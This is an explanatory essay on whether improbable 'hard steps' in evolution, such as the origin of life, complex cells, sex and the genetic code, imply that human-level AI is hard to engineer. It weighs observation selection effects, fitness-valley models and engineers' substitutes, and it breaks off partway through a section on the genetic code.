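# Which Hard Steps in Evolution Bear on the Difficulty of AI

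## What is a hard step, and why might one tell us how difficult AI is?

Some philosophers and computer scientists infer that because evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can produce it too. This is the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence, and its strength depends partly on how lucky evolution was on Earth. A hard step is an event that must happen before intelligent observers can exist, but that would not happen on most planets while they remain habitable. The origins of life and of complex cells may both have been hard steps. If only one planet in a trillion gets past such a step, and Earth was the lucky one, does that make it any harder to build human-level AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive tasks?

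### The evolutionary argument

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that intelligence had evolved more than once. Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) both include species that he thought intelligent, and they evolved large brains separately. He pictured their common ancestor as something like a hydra with a primitive nerve net. He counted birds as a further case, since some of their learning depends on forebrain regions that mammals lack. Moravec reasoned that if a blind process had produced intelligence several times, people could have "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He drew a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

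The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in steps. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives, it runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something stops them, people will produce human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might stop people include a nuclear war and a decision not to go ahead. The conditional in the middle rests on the idea that evolution has no foresight, so people, who can plan, should be much faster at finding anything it can find.

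Chalmers saw that a critic could object that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck". He therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that the argument starts from the claim that evolution produced intelligence in that way. A critic who believes the luck was extraordinary must now deny that claim, which Chalmers still found plausible. This makes it clearer where the two sides disagree, but settling the disagreement would still require some way of telling whether the luck was ordinary or extraordinary.

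In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments that people had been conflating. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and add the premise that, if it did, producing intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution. The arguments differ in how they then infer how hard it is for human engineers to produce intelligence.

The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as evidence of how hard the problem of producing intelligence is. If intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, then it should not be extremely hard to engineer, and engineers will probably manage before too long anything that is not extremely hard. The argument rests on the claim that a search through the space of possible algorithms, by whatever method, does not need fantastic luck to find one that gives human-level intelligence on hardware people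 can build. It also assumes some confidence in engineers, which must be justified by something other than biology. Shulman and Bostrom add that too much confidence would make the evolutionary evidence unnecessary, because engineers that good could be expected to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more literal. It supposes that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the relevant part of the selection that took place in nature. Engineers could then run genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones, and expect results comparable to nature's. (Shulman and Bostrom thought the hardware for a straightforward rerun would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law.)

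Both arguments fail if intelligence was hard to evolve, though for different reasons. If intelligence appears on only one life-bearing planet in a trillion, evolution's success on Earth was extraordinary luck, and it is little evidence about whether an engineer's ordinary search would succeed. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also be impractical, because simulating one Earth would almost certainly not produce intelligence, and doing so reliably would take something like a trillion simulated Earths.

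### The observation selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to question whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth shows that intelligence was easy to evolve. It may seem to, since Earth is the only planet whose history we know in detail, and intelligence did evolve here.

In the scenario they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 has it. (The universe would have to be far larger than the part that telescopes can reach to contain even one such planet, but it may well be.)

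In either scenario, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved, because lifeless planets and planets that never got beyond bacteria have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where every step they needed has happened, however unlikely those steps were. We would expect to find that people evolved in either scenario, so we cannot tell from that fact alone which one is true.

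In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that it is sensible to conclude from the existence of bats that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, but suspect to draw the same conclusion about intelligence from the existence of people. People could have existed without bats, so if sonar were fantastically improbable, they would very likely have found themselves on a planet without it. Shulman and Bostrom's paper gives a numerical example. It starts with two hypotheses that seem equally likely, that echolocation exists on 1% of the planets with observers or that it exists on all of them. Finding echolocation on Earth then favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. The same comparison for intelligence leaves the odds unchanged, because every planet with observers has intelligence under either hypothesis.

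The bias extends beyond the last stage to anything observers needed in order to exist, which may include nervous systems, complex cells, life itself and even the layout of the Solar System. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) found the same bias in a statistical model of a chain of transitions. As they increased the expected waiting times without limit, the probability of the dates that observers see on Earth did not fall to zero. Observers will find that any transition they depend on has happened, "no matter how improbable the transition event".

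Chalmers partly conceded this point in a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*. He wrote that observer effects and the complexity of evolutionary history raised enough doubt about the evolutionary argument to give it "a secondary role". He preferred to base his case on brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in a computer.

Philosophers disagree about how far the selection effect undermines the evolutionary argument. One rule for reasoning from one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist, which makes Hard Intelligence almost impossible to believe. A rival rule treats oneself as a random pick from whatever observers there are, and leaves Hard Intelligence open. Even without settling this dispute, we can learn a good deal by asking which evolutionary steps could have depended on luck and whether engineers face the same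 steps.

### Hard steps and easy steps

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this vocabulary in 1983 while arguing that intelligent life is rare in the universe. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) explains it with dice. Getting two sixes in a row is easy if there is time for hundreds of throws, and hard if there is time for only a dozen. It takes 42 throws on average. The chance of getting it within 12 throws is about 24%, but within 300 it is nearly certain.

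A planet's habitable window is the period in which it can support the life in question. Earth's window is about 5 to 6 billion years long, with roughly 1 billion left. A hard step is one that must happen for intelligent observers to evolve, and that has an expected waiting time that is long compared with the window. An easy step is also necessary, but it almost always happens within the window once its preconditions are in place. A step that only one planet in a trillion gets past would have an expected waiting time of about a trillion windows, or more than a billion trillion years. Several milder steps could produce the same overall odds, since their chances multiply.

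Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) stress in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that a hard step must be both improbable in the time available and something observers depend on. Echolocation would not qualify even if it were wildly improbable, because people get by without it. But a hard step need not have happened in a human ancestor. Cyanobacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and animals rely on that oxygen even though they descend from quite different cells.

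To recognise hard steps, most authors look for single-origin innovations, which are traits that appear to have evolved only once in the surviving record of life. Observers need a hard step to have happened once, but a second occurrence would take further luck that their existence doesn't require, so an improbable step should not show up twice. Image-forming eyes fail this test because they evolved perhaps 40 separate times. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a step was hard, since a trait may look unique only because the other lineages that had it died out.

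Carter first suggested two candidates, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Others have added many more. The 2025 journal version of the paper by Mills and colleagues compares the candidates in eight publications. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Six include eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, such as animals, plants and fungi), five include oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and four include complex animals. This agreement is weak evidence that these steps were hard, though, because the publications largely rely on the same fossils and reasoning. Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps.

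Even people who accept the model disagree about which steps were hard. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but counts only photosynthesis, probably eukaryotes, and the combination of traits that sets humans apart from other animals as hard steps. He sees no compelling reason to think that the origin of life was unlikely. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original pair. They argue that a code is useless without machinery to read it, and the machinery depends on the code, so the two have to become established together.

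The table gives approximate dates for the steps that matter most here. For the older steps, most dates mark the earliest good evidence, so the steps themselves may have come earlier.

| Candidate step | Approximate date | Basis for the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life | At least 3.5 billion years ago, perhaps 4.1 billion | Microfossils and microbial mats; older carbon traces (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) |
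| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | By 2.9 to 2.45 billion years ago | Brief traces of oxygen, then a lasting rise in the atmosphere (Watson); Carter puts cyanobacteria at 3.5 billion |
| Eukaryotes | By about 1.7 billion years ago | Fossil cells (Watson) |
| Sex | By 1.2 billion years ago | Fossil red algae; sex may be as old as eukaryotes (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) |
| Animals | About 800 to 600 million years ago | Estimated split from other lineages, then large fossils (Watson) |
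| Nervous systems | At least 560 million years ago | The common ancestor of humans and octopuses had a simple one (Shulman and Bostrom) |
| Humans | Separate lineage for 6 to 7 million years; *Homo sapiens* for about 200,000 | Split from the chimpanzee lineage; arrival of the species (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) |
| Technology | The present, in geological terms | Scientific civilisation, the last step on Carter's list |

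The comparison of eight publications has no separate entry for nervous systems. This makes sense because most of those authors wanted to know how common intelligent life is, and a trillion-to-one step would make it equally rare whether that step was the first cell or the first brain.

What a hard step implies for AI depends greatly on where in evolution it occurred. Shulman and Bostrom observe that computers run on electricity, so nobody who builds one has to reinvent the molecules that supply living cells with energy, although those molecules may have taken a large share of evolution's effort. If the trillion-to-one step was the origin of the genetic code, we should expect a very empty universe, but AI would be no harder to build. If it was instead some obscure change in early nervous systems that later allowed brains to grow more capable as they grew larger, AI researchers might need to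 find an equivalent, and the existence of human brains would not be evidence that it is easy to find. For each candidate in the table, we therefore need to judge both how unlikely the step was for evolution and whether an engineer has to take it at all.

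## When is a step that was hard for evolution also hard for an engineer?

A hard step need not have anything to do with thinking. As *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out, the model works for any stage in the history of life, including stages much simpler than human civilisation. To judge whether a hard step also makes human-level AI harder to build, we can ask four questions:

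1. Does a thinking machine need what the step produced?
2. If so, do engineers already have it, or something that does the same job?
3. Was the step hard because of the way natural selection searches, or because designs that work are rare?
4. Can engineers copy the finished product, or learn from it?

An evolutionary step counts fully as evidence that AI is hard to build only if it was hard because it required finding a rare design for thinking, and engineers have no substitute for that design and nothing to copy. A step that fails one of these conditions may still be evidence, but weaker evidence.

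### Needs and substitutes

Every human ancestor had to fight off infection, digest food and reproduce. A computer does none of these things, so even if the immune system had needed a trillion-to-one accident to evolve, AI would be no harder to build. A thinking machine needs energy, but engineers can supply it with electricity.

Evolution could not have made some of the engineers' substitutes. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, explain that DNA codes only for proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Adding carbon to the surface of a diamond takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes, which is one reason no animal has diamond teeth. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but can't join them into a solid piece. Bostrom and Sandberg also think evolution probably couldn't have produced fast silicon chips to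 assist an animal's neurons, however useful the chips might have been.

Their chapter is about improving people rather than building machines. They begin by asking why, if a proposed enhancement would be so good for us, we have not already evolved it. They accept three kinds of answer. Our circumstances may have changed since the trait evolved, we may want something that natural selection does not favor, or natural selection may have been unable to produce the change. An engineer building a mind can give all three answers. Energy is now plentiful, the engineer cares about intelligence rather than offspring, and the engineer can use materials and methods that animal populations never had.

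### A fitness valley with numbers

Natural selection favours a change only if its carriers leave more descendants now. Some improvements are very hard to reach because they need several changes that do harm until all of them are in place. The intermediate forms, which reproduce less well than the forms before and after them, make up a fitness valley. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a signalling molecule and its receptor. A new function may require mutations in the genes for both, and either mutation may be useless or harmful without the other.

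Their formulas give the expected wait in a population that reproduces asexually. Suppose the population has a million individuals, each required mutation occurs in one in 100 million births, and every intermediate form has a 1% disadvantage.

When an improvement needs two mutations, a new carrier of the first one appears about once every 100 generations. The first mutation is a disadvantage, so the carrier's line eventually dies out, but it includes an average of 100 carriers, counted over all its generations. The population therefore contains about one carrier per generation on average. Each carrier has a one in 10^8 chance per generation of producing offspring with the second mutation, so the complete combination first appears after about 10^8 generations.

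If three mutations are needed, the double mutants are at a disadvantage too. A double mutant appears only once every 10^8 generations, and its line again totals about 100 carriers, so the population contains an average of one millionth of a double mutant over time. Each double mutant has a one in 100 million chance of gaining the third mutation, so the wait for all three is about 10^14 generations. Every further mutation of this kind multiplies the wait by the disadvantage divided by the mutation rate, which here is a million.

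Most new combinations, even beneficial ones, also die out by chance before they can spread. If the finished combination has a 10% advantage, about one in ten survives, so the waits become 10^9 and 10^15 generations. *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* describes an earlier formula by Iwasa and colleagues for the two-mutation case in the same terms. The formula multiplies the number of carriers of the harmful mutation by the chance of the next mutation and the chance that the resulting combination spreads.

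For an organism with one generation a year, the two-mutation valley is an easy step. It takes about a billion years to cross, well within Earth's habitable window of 5 to 6 billion years. Adding a third mutation makes the step very hard, because crossing the valley would then take nearly 200,000 such windows.

These waits depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how many generations pass before a combination with a 10% advantage takes hold, with one assumption changed at a time.

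| Assumptions | Two mutations | Three mutations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A million individuals, 1% disadvantage, mutations in a fixed order | 10^9 | 10^15 |
| The mutations can happen in any order | 5 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| A billion individuals | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| The intermediate forms have no disadvantage | 3 × 10^6 | 10^8 |

The disadvantage matters most. Without it, a line of carriers can grow by luck alone. Roughly one line in 30,000 will reach about 30,000 carriers, and a line that size lasts long enough to make the second mutation likely. A 1% disadvantage keeps almost every line from growing much beyond 100 carriers. Weissman and colleagues conclude that a large population can cross even a wide valley remarkably quickly if the intermediate forms are nearly harmless. Their formulas closely matched computer simulations, with 500 runs for each setting, except near one boundary between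 cases, where the predictions were about 30% off.

Real populations may have other ways to cross valleys. Sexual reproduction can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* finds that populations cross valleys faster when the same genes do not always produce the same traits. *Game changing mutation* presents a model of sexual reproduction in which one mutation may be enough where biologists usually assume at least two. Weissman and colleagues add that biologists know very little about which arrangements of slopes and valleys are typical in nature. So the figure of 10^15 generations illustrates how selection can get stuck, and is not an estimate for any step in the history of life.

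A designer who knows which three changes are needed can make them all at once, however badly the intermediate forms would have done. Otherwise, the designer has to search for the right combination. There are about 166 million ways to choose three changes from 1,000, and a computer could test them all if each test were quick. With a million possible changes, there are about 1.7 × 10^17 combinations, which may be too many to test.

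### Evolution's other handicaps

Natural selection would be a poor way to look for intelligence even if there were no fitness valleys. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Bostrom and Sandberg report that a newborn's brain uses about 60%, and that the width of the birth canal limits the size of the head. The benefit of an improvement to the brain therefore had to outweigh the food it required and the danger it added to birth.

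Learning also had to benefit the animal within its lifetime. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman considered a small animal with a high risk of being killed. If half of these animals die every three months, only about one in 1,000 will still be alive after 30 months of learning. A longer childhood quickly does such a species far more harm than good, however much there is to learn. An AI developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays roughly ten times as much, but the model faces no such risk of death while it learns.

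Most selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as stronger immune systems, which helped people survive epidemics, and lower food needs, which helped them survive famines. Shulman also points out that every generation brings new harmful mutations, and that selection is quickest to remove the ones that most reduce survival and reproduction. Where malaria kills more people than slightly slower thinking does, selection will remove mutations that weaken malaria resistance before it removes those that impair the brain.

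Shulman and Bostrom list several more inefficiencies that an engineer could avoid even while using evolutionary methods. Much of natural selection's power goes into endless contests between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring because evolution has no record of past failures, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. An engineer could keep such records, select for intelligence directly, and make tests gradually harder so that partial progress is always rewarded. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these changes would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

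Good mutations also spread slowly, whereas a programmer who finds a better method can install it on every machine the same day. In an example from Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years in people. Even a mutation with a 10% advantage needs 92 generations, or 2,300 years.

Finally, evolution has to start from what already exists. Bostrom and Sandberg use the appendix as an example. It often becomes infected, which was life-threatening before modern surgery, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection can't remove it gradually, and removing it in a single step may not be possible. A human engineer can "think backwards" from the goal and work out which changes would achieve it.

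Human-level intelligence may be rare among animals because a slightly better brain seldom gave a net reproductive advantage, or because selection kept getting stuck where a designer would not. Rarity for either reason would be little reason to expect human-level AI to be hard to build, since AI researchers' intermediate designs don't have to survive and reproduce, and the researchers can start again from a different design.

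### When workable designs are rare

Those advantages help far less if hardly any designs work and partial solutions give no sign of progress. In a simple model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, a step requires one particular combination of N two-way choices, so a random trial has a 2^-N chance of success. For 100 choices, that is about one in 10^30. They suggest that something like this may have been true of the origins of life, complex cells and human language.

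However, a huge number of possibilities does not make the right one hard to find if partial success is a guide to it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a protein with 300 amino acids, which could take more than 10^285 shapes. Imagine an ocean of concentrated protein in which every molecule tries a trillion shapes a second at random. It would take far more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to hit on one particular shape. Yet most real proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences that are drawn towards the finished shape as they fold. (Before life began there was no selection to produce such sequences, which is why the authors think the origin of life might have taken immense luck.)

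The difficulty for an engineer depends largely on whether a half-right design for a mind works better than a wrong one. If it does, engineers may reach a good design by trial and improvement, even if the number of possible designs is enormous. Otherwise, they are searching almost as blindly as evolution did, and even their much faster search may be hopeless if the odds of success are one in 10^30.

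The answer also depends on what is rare. Perhaps very few combinations of human genes build a brain capable of language, but a great many computer programs could do the same job. The rarity of the genes would then be no evidence that the programs are rare. Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario is worse for engineers because in it workable algorithms are themselves rare, wherever one looks for them.

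We can't use the fossil record to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose one step was extremely unlikely because it required three mutations that each reduced fitness, and another because only a tiny fraction of algorithms work. If the two were equally likely to happen in any given year, their dates would follow the same pattern, and both would probably appear only once. To distinguish them, we would have to study how brains work or see what happens when engineers try to build a replacement.

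### Copying, and the steps that engineers "get to skip"

Engineers who cannot find a rare design themselves might copy it from a brain. Shulman told Patel that in the 2000s he expected human-level AI around the middle of the century, and saw neuroscience as a backstop if the algorithms proved absurdly difficult to discover. By 2023 he thought this backstop had not been very necessary. AI researchers had mostly developed their own methods and noticed afterwards that some resembled something in the brain.

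A working example is most useful to engineers who can tell which parts of it matter. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that meddling with complex evolved systems that we poorly understand often has disappointing or harmful results, and the brain is one of the most complex of these systems. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well but might still be missing some subtle feature that matters. Engineers can also learn from what brains produce without understanding brains, as they do when they train language models on human writing.

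In the same interview, Shulman considered the possibility that evolution had succeeded only through a freak accident. He thought this was not that important for AI. If the accident was in forming cells or brains at all, he said, "we get to skip that", because engineers are choosing to build computers and people already exist.

This argument is convincing for cells, which computers do without, but less so for brains, because a brain is both a machine that computes and a method of learning. A computer replaces the machine but doesn't supply the learning method. If the freak accident gave animals cells that could send fast electrical signals, engineers can skip it. But if it gave them a rule for adjusting the connections between those cells, and large brains can learn so much because of that rule, then engineers need the same rule or another that is about as good.

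Shulman's other reason, that people already exist, helps a little because it guarantees that at least one workable design exists and can be studied. But that guarantee would be of little use if nobody could work out the design. His claim about brains is therefore partly a prediction that engineers will either discover a good enough way of learning or copy one. The success of deep learning, the use of large artificial neural networks that learn from data, is evidence for that prediction. People had computers for decades before they had programs that could learn in this way, so the existence of computers alone is not evidence for it.

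### Steps that were easy for evolution

Conversely, a step that was easy for evolution can be hard for an engineer. Bostrom and Sandberg describe evolution's limits at length but advise caution in appealing to them, because evolution has often done with primitive means what people cannot do with the most advanced technology. For example, animals of every kind survive and reproduce in the wild, but Shulman and Bostrom mention in passing that this would be a serious technical difficulty for anyone who wanted to evolve robots in the same way.

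Evolution also had resources that no engineer can match. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today, and about 10^19 insects. Populations that large can make up for much inefficiency. In the valley example above, a population 1,000 times as large crossed 1,000 times as quickly. Even a step that microbes took without unusual luck might have needed more trials than engineers could ever run, if the engineers had only trial and error to rely on.

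Evolution could also test its designs in the real world, without having to simulate it. Engineers would need an infeasible amount of computing power to repeat the process in a simulation accurate to the smallest physical detail. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers would need such realism. They think it more plausible that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature.

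The ease of a step in nature cannot establish that engineers can do without much of what evolution already had. That is a judgement about engineering. Crows and octopuses, for example, both came to use tools, though their lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from their last common ancestor to tool use. But that ancestor already had a simple nervous system, while a robotics team has to find its own starting point.

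## Would a rare origin of life or of complex cells say anything about AI?

Most of the usual candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the first animals, came before nervous systems. Even if several of these were trillion-to-one accidents, most of them provided things that engineers can get in other ways, such as energy or a means of copying information. The genetic code, sex and the organisation of the genome need more thought, because they may have made evolution better at finding new designs, which AI researchers also have to do.

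### The origin of life

Natural selection could begin once the Earth had molecules that copied themselves with occasional errors. Many biologists think the first of these molecules were RNA, a relative of DNA that can both store information and speed up chemical reactions. An RNA molecule that speeds up a reaction is called a ribozyme.

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed why such a start might be difficult. With one copying error per 100 units, about 37% of the copies of a 100-unit molecule are perfect, but only about one in 23,000 copies of a 1,000-unit molecule. Unless the perfect copies reproduce fast enough to make up for this, errors swamp the original sequence. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives the condition for survival as

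(1 − μ)^L > 1/s

where L is the length of the molecule, μ is the chance of an error at each unit, and s is the best sequence's rate of reproduction divided by the population's average. For small error rates, the greatest sustainable length is about ln(s)/μ. A sequence that reproduces 2.7 times as fast as the average can therefore be about 100 units long with one error per 100 units, or 1,000 units long with one error per 1,000.

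Modern cells copy far longer genomes because they have enzymes that correct mistakes. But *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) points out that the shortest known genetic instructions for such an enzyme are much longer than 100 units. A genome would therefore need the enzyme before it could grow long enough to encode it, a problem known as Eigen's paradox. Theorists have proposed several ways out, but as of 2025 nobody had demonstrated one in an experiment.

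*Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome* (2026) suggests that RNA-copying molecules may have become longer and more accurate together. A short molecule that copies RNA starts safely below the length limit. If a mutation makes it more accurate, its descendants inherit the improvement and can be slightly longer, which leaves room for further improvements. No step has to be large, but the process can start only if a very short molecule can copy RNA.

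Until recently, the known ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 units long. By 2013, one of them could make a strand longer than itself, but it could not copy its own sequence, according to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) reports a ribozyme of only 45 units. The researchers started with about 12 trillion random sequences and selected the best for 18 rounds. The resulting ribozyme can build its complementary strand and, in a separate reaction, use that strand to build another copy of itself. Both reactions are very slow, with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days, and the second needed a six-unit piece that the researchers had prepared.

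The ribozyme is also still too inaccurate, getting only 94.1% of the units right when it builds its complementary strand. By Eigen's formula, a 45-unit molecule copied with that accuracy would have to reproduce more than 15 times as fast as the population's average to survive. At 97.4%, which a larger ribozyme has reached, it would have to reproduce about 3.3 times as fast. A more detailed model by Gianni and colleagues, based on the measured performance of thousands of mutants, predicted that working variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population at 94.1% accuracy and about 12% at 97.4%.

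Even so short a ribozyme may also have been unlikely to form by chance. There are about 10^27 possible RNA sequences of 45 units, and according to *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome*, 40 to 50 units may be too many to come together spontaneously. Gianni and colleagues estimate that only about one random sequence in 10^16 would fold into their ribozyme. But they found it and two unrelated ones in a pool of far fewer sequences, which suggests that many other sequences can do the same job. The experiment makes an easy origin of life more plausible, though a hard one remains quite possible.

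An AI developer can ignore Eigen's paradox, which arises because a primitive genome has to contain the instructions for its own error correction. A computer can check a file for errors using software stored outside the file. Someone using a genetic algorithm faces a version of Eigen's limit, since too many mutations will destroy good solutions as fast as selection finds them, but they can lower the mutation rate by changing one number or keep an unmutated copy of the best solution.

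### Photosynthesis and complex cells

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis gave life an enormous supply of energy and, eventually, an atmosphere that animals could breathe. Using light for energy was probably not the hard part. Mills and colleagues note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that bacteria evolved that ability at least twice, once with chlorophyll and once with retinal, a different light-absorbing molecule. Only the ancestors of cyanobacteria are known to have evolved the version that releases oxygen. This may be because the chemistry was extremely difficult, or because the first oxygen producers outcompeted any later ones. In either case, AI does not need to repeat this step, which supplied energy and oxygen, because computers need only electricity.

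Complex cells, or eukaryotes, can have much longer genomes than bacteria, and *Eukaryotes evade information storage-replication rate trade-off with endosymbiont assistance* (2025) proposes a reason. A bacterium starts copying its chromosome at a single place, so a longer genome takes longer to copy, and selection for rapid reproduction keeps it short. Eukaryotes start at many places at once, and in this theoretical model the number of places depends partly on mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy.

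Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside an archaeon, a member of another group of simple microbes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two reasons to think this was very unlikely. One is that the archaeon seems to have taken in the bacterium without the complex machinery that modern eukaryotes use to fold their outer membrane around other cells and engulf them. Only eukaryotes have this machinery, and biologists are unsure how the archaeon took in the bacterium without it.

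The new partnership then had to survive damage to the host's genes. Bacteria that burst inside the archaeon would have released DNA that could insert itself into those genes. Some of that DNA consisted of introns, stretches that interrupt a gene and that a cell must cut out of the RNA copy before it makes a protein. Eukaryotes cut them out with molecular machines called spliceosomes, and the nucleus holds the RNA back until the cutting is finished. The first host had neither spliceosomes nor a nucleus, so introns spreading through its genes would have left it with few working proteins. It needed to evolve both before the accumulating damage drove its tiny population to extinction.

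An amoeba called *Paulinella* similarly took in a cyanobacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the separate event that gave plants their chloroplasts. Mills and colleagues use this case to show how easily a second origin could disappear from the record, since biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. But it is weak evidence of how hard the first mitochondrion was to acquire, because an amoeba is already a eukaryote with the machinery for engulfing cells.

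Even if complex cells were very unlikely to evolve, engineers don't need most of the abilities those cells gained. They can store as much information as they can afford, copy different parts of a file at the same time, and power a computer without an equivalent of mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. This step could still matter mainly because neurons are eukaryotic cells. If simple models of neurons leave out something important for thought, engineers will need an equivalent, but they won't have to repeat the merger with bacteria that made it possible.

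### Sex and many-celled bodies

Sex can combine good mutations from different individuals, but it may have been hard to evolve because an organism has to divide its chromosomes accurately, find a partner, and pass only half of its genes to each offspring.

Sex can speed up an evolutionary search greatly. Suppose a genome has 10,000 switches, each with a better and a worse setting, and two unrelated parents each have 6,000 set well. The parents will differ at about 4,800 switches. A child that gets each switch at random from one parent or the other will have 6,000 good settings on average, typically give or take about 35. The better half of a large family will therefore average about 28 more good settings than the parents. Without sex, a lineage depends on new mutations, most of which do harm in this example, and it gains only about one good setting per generation even at the best mutation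 rate. Shulman and Bostrom cite the physicist David MacKay, who calculated upper limits on the speed of selection with and without sex in a similar model, where the effects of genes add up.

If researchers tried to evolve AI from asexual programs and waited for sex to appear by itself, the difficulty of evolving sex could matter a great deal. In practice they would write the mixing of parent programs into the algorithm. It would be harder to get a population of programs that still work after mixing. Two members of a species have mostly the same genes in the same order, so their child gets a complete set. But joining the first half of one program to the second half of an unrelated one usually produces a program that crashes.

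Researchers who train neural networks by gradient descent avoid even this problem. Their software calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect its errors, then changes all the numbers together in the directions that should reduce the errors. If the 10,000 switches were dials, one such calculation would show which way to turn every dial. The researchers don't need to combine improvements that arise in different members of a population, so even if sex was hard to evolve, that would be almost no evidence about how hard their own task is.

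Multicellularity is the easiest of these steps to judge. It let cells specialise, and some eventually became neurons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that it evolved independently more than 40 times, which is strong evidence that it was not a trillion-to-one step once suitable cells existed. Large, complex bodies are rarer, but at least four living lineages besides animals have them, including land plants and mushroom-forming fungi.

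Animals may still be special, because their cells lack the rigid walls of plant and fungal cells and can swallow other cells, which they do to feed, fight infection and grow. Complex bodies built from such cells are known only in animals. But those cells had to evolve ways to live together and to stop any one of them from multiplying at the expense of the rest, as a cancer cell does. An engineer connecting a million processing units faces neither problem.

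### The genetic code as an algorithmic bottleneck

Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the genetic code was hard to evolve for a reason that has more to do with information than chemistry. They define an algorithmic bottleneck as a transition that requires a symbolic code, an interpreter to carry it out, and a loop in which the code helps specify its own interpreter. In a cell, groups of three DNA letters stand for amino acids. Ribosomes and other molecules, which are themselves made from instructions in the DNA, read an RNA copy of the letters and build proteins.

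They write the interpreter as I = f(C), because the code C specifies it. They write the code as C = g(I), because the organism the interpreter helps build preserves and reproduces the code. To get past the bottleneck, evolution must find a stable pair for which C = g(f(C)). If the interpreter is unreliable, it will make faulty parts for the next interpreter, and the system may fail before selection can improve it.

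Part of the difficulty is that cells needed to share a code. Each of the 64 groups of three letters could stand for any of 20 amino acids or for "stop", which gives more than 10^84 possible codes. Many of these might work well, but a gene written in one code is useless to a cell that reads another. Prokopenko and colleagues treat this as a game between senders and receivers, in which both do well if they settle on the same code and badly if errors or delays spoil the message. Early cells were also in a second game, because some made useful substances that leaked out and others took them without contributing. A better code could help cells control this freeloading, and cooperation could reward cells with compatible codes, so failure in either game could lead to failure in the other.

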